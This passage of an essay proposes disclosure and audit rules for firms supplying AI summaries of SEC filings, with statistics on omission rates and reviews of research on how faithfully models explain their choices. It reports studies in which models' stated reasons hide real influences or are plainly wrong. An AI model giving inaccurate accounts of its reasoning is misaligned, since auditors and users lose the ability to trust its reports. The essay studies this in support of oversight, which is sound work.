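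Investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty, and the SEC can penalize them for misleading claims about their tools. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI. The charges concerned the firms' marketing, not errors in a model's output.

A software company that sells the same summary to every subscriber may not count as an adviser. The law excludes publishers of genuine, regular and impersonal financial commentary, and the Supreme Court read that exclusion broadly in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a tool that answers each user's questions. FINRA's standard on fair and balanced communications comes closest to a rule about emphasis, but it doesn't limit how many risks a summary may omit or require anyone to measure the omissions.

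## Where the comparison with mandatory disclosure holds and where it fails

One remedy for unmeasured omissions would be to require firms that supply AI summaries to disclose the summaries' weaknesses, as the SEC requires public companies to disclose their risks. Parts of that approach would work well, but only with the right report as the counterpart to the 10-K.

### Three different reports

A company reports on its risks, and a model's reading describes what the company wrote. The *supplier*, the firm that runs the model and provides its readings to others, could also report on how it produces those readings.

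| Report | Subject | What an outsider can check it against | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's risk section | The company's risks | Public information, but not the company's internal records | The company and its certifying officers |
| Model's reading | The filing | The filing itself | The supplier |
| Supplier's report | Prompts, rules, rejected answers and error rates | The readings, but not the supplier's internal records | The supplier |

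The supplier's report is a closer match to the company's risk section than the reading is, even though the reading also lists risks, because a supplier knows things about its readings that customers can't see. In the Skyworks case, a customer could have found the discarded shock by reading the filing, but only someone with access to the pipeline could have learned that it was discarded because four unrelated quotations had failed a check.

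Disclosure rules therefore suit the supplier's method, while an auditor can check the readings directly.

### What carries over

A 10-K has fixed items, so a reader can see when one is missing. But if a model's summary never mentions covenants, the reader can't tell whether the filing had none, the model overlooked them or the software rejected the model's answer. A standard form with a separate entry for each of these cases would let the reader tell which one applied.

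Companies also follow a stated criterion, materiality. A supplier would have to write its own definition of a risk and publish it separately from the prompt, because the prompt can differ from the definition, as it did for dormant covenants in the study by Gun. The supplier would still have to measure its errors, because models may not apply the published definition consistently.

Comparability carries over only in part to model readings. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's tests of seven models on earnings calls, differences between calls on which the models agreed explained only 34% of the variation in scores. Another 33% arose because some models consistently scored higher than others, and 32% because particular calls raised or lowered some models' scores more than others'. The seven models' average score met a conventional reliability standard for ranking calls on ten of the 13 measures, but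 met it for the level of the scores on only five. An investor therefore can't safely compare one supplier's score of 0.6 with another's 0.4. Suppliers' error rates would be comparable if they all tested their readings on the same filings.

The officers who certify a 10-K could also have a counterpart at the model's supplier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt were used and who approved them, but this information is often scattered across logs, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes an *audit trail*, a dated record that shows any tampering and lists approvals and exceptions beside the technical changes. An officer of the supplier could certify that this record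 is complete, which is a much more modest promise than certifying every reading.

Outside review may work better for a model's readings than for 10-Ks, because SEC staff depend heavily on what a company tells them, while someone reviewing a reading has the whole source text. But to review the supplier's method, the reviewer would also need the supplier's stored outputs, including the rejected ones.

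### Where the comparison breaks down

Alphabet's investors could not have discovered the Google+ flaw by reading its 10-K more carefully. Securities law relies on duties and penalties partly because outsiders can't see what a company knows. But a careful outsider can catch an error in a language model's reading of a disclosure, even one the supplier has never noticed.

Even a model that does well on such a check can mislead readers if the filing itself is misleading. A supplier that advertises "99% accuracy" should make clear that the figure measures agreement with the filing.

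A model can also easily reread the same filing, and its answer may change. Gun reran the smaller Gemma model on 500 randomly chosen filings with identical inputs and settings. The model's answer on whether the filing stated a covenant threshold changed for 2.8% of them. Its average disagreement with the three other models was 5.3%, about twice the rate at which its own answer changed.

Because a language model is easy to rerun, an auditor can run experiments on it that nobody could run on a company. A supplier can also run many tests and report only the most flattering result. Suppose a supplier tries 20 prompts, each of which misses 5% of risks, and tests each one on a separate random sample of 100 risks. The chance that at least one prompt will show no more than one miss is about 53%. If the supplier publishes only the best result, customers may see an error rate of 1% or less. A fair test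 would use a new sample after the supplier has chosen its prompt.

Intent and liability don't apply to the model itself. A fraud claim depends partly on what a company knew, and a model can't pay damages. But the people who run the model can know about its errors. If a supplier measured a 12% omission rate and advertised that its summaries covered "every material risk", its customers would have a complaint much like those about companies' half-truths. A supplier that never measured its error rate would be harder to accuse of knowing about it, and a compulsory test would remove that reason not to measure.

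### Opposite pressures on length

Fear of lawsuits pushes companies to list too many risks. Suppliers have reason to list too few, because customers notice at once if a summary is too long but rarely notice a missing risk. The average S&P 500 company lists 32 risk factors, so a summary with room for ten has to drop 22 even if the model makes no mistakes.

These pressures come from the penalties for each kind of mistake, so a change in the penalties could reverse them. If the law made suppliers liable for every material risk they left out, they would probably respond as companies have, with longer lists and more disclaimers, and customers would then have a second document too long to read.

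A better rule would let suppliers omit risk factors but require them to disclose which ones they omitted. Item 105 already requires companies to give each risk factor a subcaption. A ten-item summary could end with the subcaptions of the 22 risk factors it left out, which would take up little space. A lender who saw "We may not comply with our loan covenants" in that list would know to open the filing.

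### Asking a model to explain its ranking

The SEC requires companies to explain their own risks because companies know the most about them. By the same logic, an auditor could ask a model why it ranked one risk above another. The model's answer, called a *self-explanation*, is the closest counterpart to a company's self-reported risk factors.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations may be inaccurate because models lack access to the internal processes behind their outputs. It adds that the same model can explain the same input differently from one run to the next. Other researchers have tested whether self-explanations are accurate despite these problems.

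*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. The experimenter changes one factor in the input, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions that factor. In the invented filing, an auditor could change the main customer's share of revenue from 60% to 6% and interpret the result as follows.

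| | Explanation mentions the customer's share | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking changes | Accurate | Hides a real influence |
| Ranking stays the same | Cites something that made no difference | Accurate |

### Stated priorities and actual summaries

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on emphasis. The researchers measured what models kept in their summaries and also asked the same models to rate the importance of each kind of information from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the ratings and the summaries averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for the weakest model to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

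The ratings were also much less stable. Their correlation between repeated runs averaged 0.45, compared with 0.98 for the measure based on summaries. In one example from medical trials, the model rated the importance of statistical results at 4.0 and sensibly explained that they are essential for judging the findings. Their importance was 2.5 on the same scale when measured from the summaries, while all three physicians rated it 5.

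The models rated information for a whole type of document, so they might do better if asked about one filing. Still, the result is a reason to test a model's summaries rather than rely on its account of its priorities.

### Experiments with known weights

A model's explanation of its own choices is hard to grade if nobody knows its real reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models learned to choose between two options, such as two apartments, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Random weights from −100 to 100 determined how much each person cared about each of five attributes. The training data included 50 example choices for each person but not the weights.

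The researchers used the models' new choices to work out the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
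| Trained preferences, after practice at reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the model already had, after the same practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation, because the original models could barely guess the weights. The last row shows that practice also helped with preferences the researchers had not created. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones. Even 0.74 leaves nearly half unexplained, although the best result for people, about 0.80, is not much higher.

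Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training the models on the choices may also have taught them to give matching reports. Weighing five numerical attributes is also much simpler than weighing 32 passages of legal prose.

### Explanations as predictions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether each of two patients had heart disease. The questions in a pair were closely related, and in most of the data sets they differed in at most two details. Five other models saw the answer to the first question and predicted the answer to the second, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

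Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some useful knowledge of their own behaviour, which is evidence against the more sceptical view in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

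But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Larger models may explain their decisions more accurately. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models explain a decision by editing the input in a way that should change the decision. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that did change it. Mayne and colleagues saw improvement with size in two families of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a supplier's newest model gives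 the most accurate explanations.

### Testing a stated reason

An auditor can also test a single reason a model gives. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models questions such as which film's director died later. Each model chose from several candidates with short profiles, then named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that kind of fact and asked again, and also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length for comparison.

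With three models and four candidates, adding the supposedly missing fact moved the choice to the edited candidate more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not statistically clear with three other models, or when the original three chose from six candidates. In the six-candidate test, even the irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticized than to one it hadn't mentioned. Some of the switching may therefore have been unrelated to the stated reason.

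About 32% of the model's specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile already contained the fact described as missing. An auditor can easily catch this kind of error in a risk reading. If the stated reason for leaving out the covenant is that the filing gives no threshold, the auditor can check the filing for one.

A reason can also be true but incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 models explain why a set of rules had denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to disqualify them, but the model mentioned only the assets. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused again because of the home.

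When several rules applied, explanations often gave a correct reason but left out others the person needed to address. Of 17,859 explanations that included at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have left the person's request denied even if the person had acted on them. The strongest commercial models did much better, and asking for every reason helped open models. Judge models that checked only whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation. A strong judge model detected the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

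Suppose a model's stated reason for ranking the covenant low is that the lender had waived a breach. An auditor can delete the waiver from a copy of the filing and run the model again. If the covenant moves up, the explanation gains support. If it doesn't, the waiver may have been irrelevant, or another reason, such as the small size of the loan, may have been enough to keep the ranking low. The auditor should therefore ask for all the reasons, then delete the facts behind them separately and together.

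A model's explanation of its own reading is therefore a lead to follow up, like a manager's answer to a financial auditor. Collecting written justifications from several models doesn't remove the need for follow-up. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that models' justifications differed considerably even for sentiment, the measure on which their scores agreed most. Some models cited the same feature of a call to support opposite assessments.

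### A standard report on readings

Gun's checklist for researchers who release data extracted by a model covers sources, missing outputs, acceptance rules, samples, definitions and audits. A supplier's report could start from that list and add the model version, a responsible person and tests of emphasis. The last column of the table below describes a hypothetical supplier that has read 1,000 filings.

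| Item | What the supplier reports | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Exact version, settings, full prompt and dates of use | Version 4.2, with one prompt since 1 March |
| Responsible person | Who approved the current set-up | Head of research |
| Sections read | Parts of the filing the model received, and filings without them | Items 1A and 7, no exhibits; 40 filings had no Item 1A |
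| Definitions and labels | What counts as one risk, and which labels count | Each captioned risk factor is one risk; "other" gets its own total |
| Acceptance rules | Checks that can reject or alter an answer | A failed quotation removes one risk, not the whole list |
| Missing outputs | Rejected or unfinished answers, kept separate from "no risk found" | 12 filings unresolved |
| Error rates | Omissions and injections in a validation sample, with its size and design | No omissions among 300 sampled risks |
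| Emphasis tests | Changes after reordering, beside changes after a plain rerun | Top five risks changed in 9% of reordered filings and 4% of reruns |

The entry for missing outputs should also cover risks that the software deletes after the model answers. Gun's pipeline removed any economic shock dated after the filing year. This rule accounts for about 2% of the shock lists it recorded as empty. Most of the deletions seem to have been right, since a judge model rated only about 6% of the deleted shocks as valid. Even so, people using the data should know whether a list is empty because the model found no shocks or because a rule deleted them.

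A supplier that uses several models should also report how changing a processing rule affects their results. Gun's covenant paper recommends counting how many filings two models both read differently after the change, and how many only one of them does.

A general report can go out of date. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding AI applications accountable, warns that such documentation records what developers intended, and that later changes to the prompt or model may alter what the system does. Each reading therefore needs its own record of the model version, prompt, settings and source text. These records have no standard format yet. A new model version should also trigger a new test and a notice to customers, much as a company must file an 8-K after an important event.

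### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose a supplier's pipeline is meant to list every risk. A tester draws 300 risks at random from the filings, independently of one another, and finds all of them in the readings. The true omission rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of finding no omissions in 300 tries is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

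(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit for the same sample is 1.2%. Gun reports this second kind of limit. In the covenant study, readers checked 120 filings that had no debt exhibit and that all four models had marked "no". They found no ordinary maintenance tests, which gave an upper limit of 3.0%.

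For a company with 32 risk factors, an omission rate of 1% would mean one missing risk in about every three filings. The upper limit on the omission rate is higher for severe risks because the sample contains fewer of them. If one risk in five is severe, as in the invented filing, the sample contains about 60 severe risks, and finding all 60 gives an upper limit of 4.9%. The tester could sample severe risks more heavily, but someone would have to decide which risks are severe.

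The calculation also assumes that omissions are independent of each other. A tester could get 300 risks more easily by taking 30 from each of ten filings, but a model that stops reading early may miss many risks in the same filing. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between omissions in the same filing.

| Sample of 300 risks | Correlation within a filing | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
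|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of 300 filings | Not relevant | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 from each of ten filings | 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 30 from each of ten filings | 1 | 10 | 26% |

If a supplier reports "no omissions in 300 risks" without describing how it chose those risks, readers cannot tell whether the claim is strong or very weak.

### Objections to compulsory reports

The history of Item 1A suggests that a compulsory report could fill up with boilerplate. A supplier's lawyers might add a page of warnings that AI can make mistakes, and customers would learn nothing from it. Requiring numbers would help, since a supplier can't answer a request for an omission rate with a general warning. The supplier could still choose an easy sample or a convenient definition of a risk, so the rule would have to specify both.

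Suppliers could also tune their systems to the test. A supplier that knew which filings were in the validation sample could perfect its readings of those and neglect the rest. An outside tester could prevent this by waiting until the supplier had stored its readings of new filings, then choosing which readings to check. Tuning is less worrying for the reordering test, because a model whose readings of unseen filings are unaffected by arbitrary changes of order has improved. A crude fixed rule could still pass that test, so the report would also need evidence from human readers.

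Cost is a more serious objection for small suppliers. The sampling test requires less reading than it might seem, because the tester reads only one risk factor from each filing. At the average length Kingsley and Jaconi found, 300 risk factors fill about 134 pages, or roughly nine full risk sections. The tester would have to choose filings in proportion to their number of risk factors, so that each risk had the same chance of selection. A second reader would double the work, and testing for risks outside Item 1A would require much more reading.

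The test also needs checking, which adds to the cost. An early version of Rastogi's software misread some answers, and in 17.1% of the responses that could settle the matter it recorded the option the model had rejected. Without the correction, Rastogi would have reported six statistically clear effects instead of four. A regulator could reduce the burden by exempting firms that use readings only internally. Large investors could demand the report by contract without waiting for a law. The case for a legal duty is strongest where suppliers serve small investors, who have less power to demand evidence.

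The hardest objection is that there is no agreed way to weight risks, so a report can't state how often a summary gives a risk the wrong emphasis. The EU's amended rule on prospectuses suggests a weaker requirement, because it holds each company to its own assessment of its risks.

A supplier could likewise publish the priorities its summaries should follow, such as putting anything that threatens a company's ability to repay its debts before routine legal costs. An auditor could then check whether the summaries follow them. A lender and an insurer might disagree about those priorities, but both would know what the supplier had promised. If a summary still placed the covenant below a change in tax law, the supplier could not defend the order as a matter of taste.
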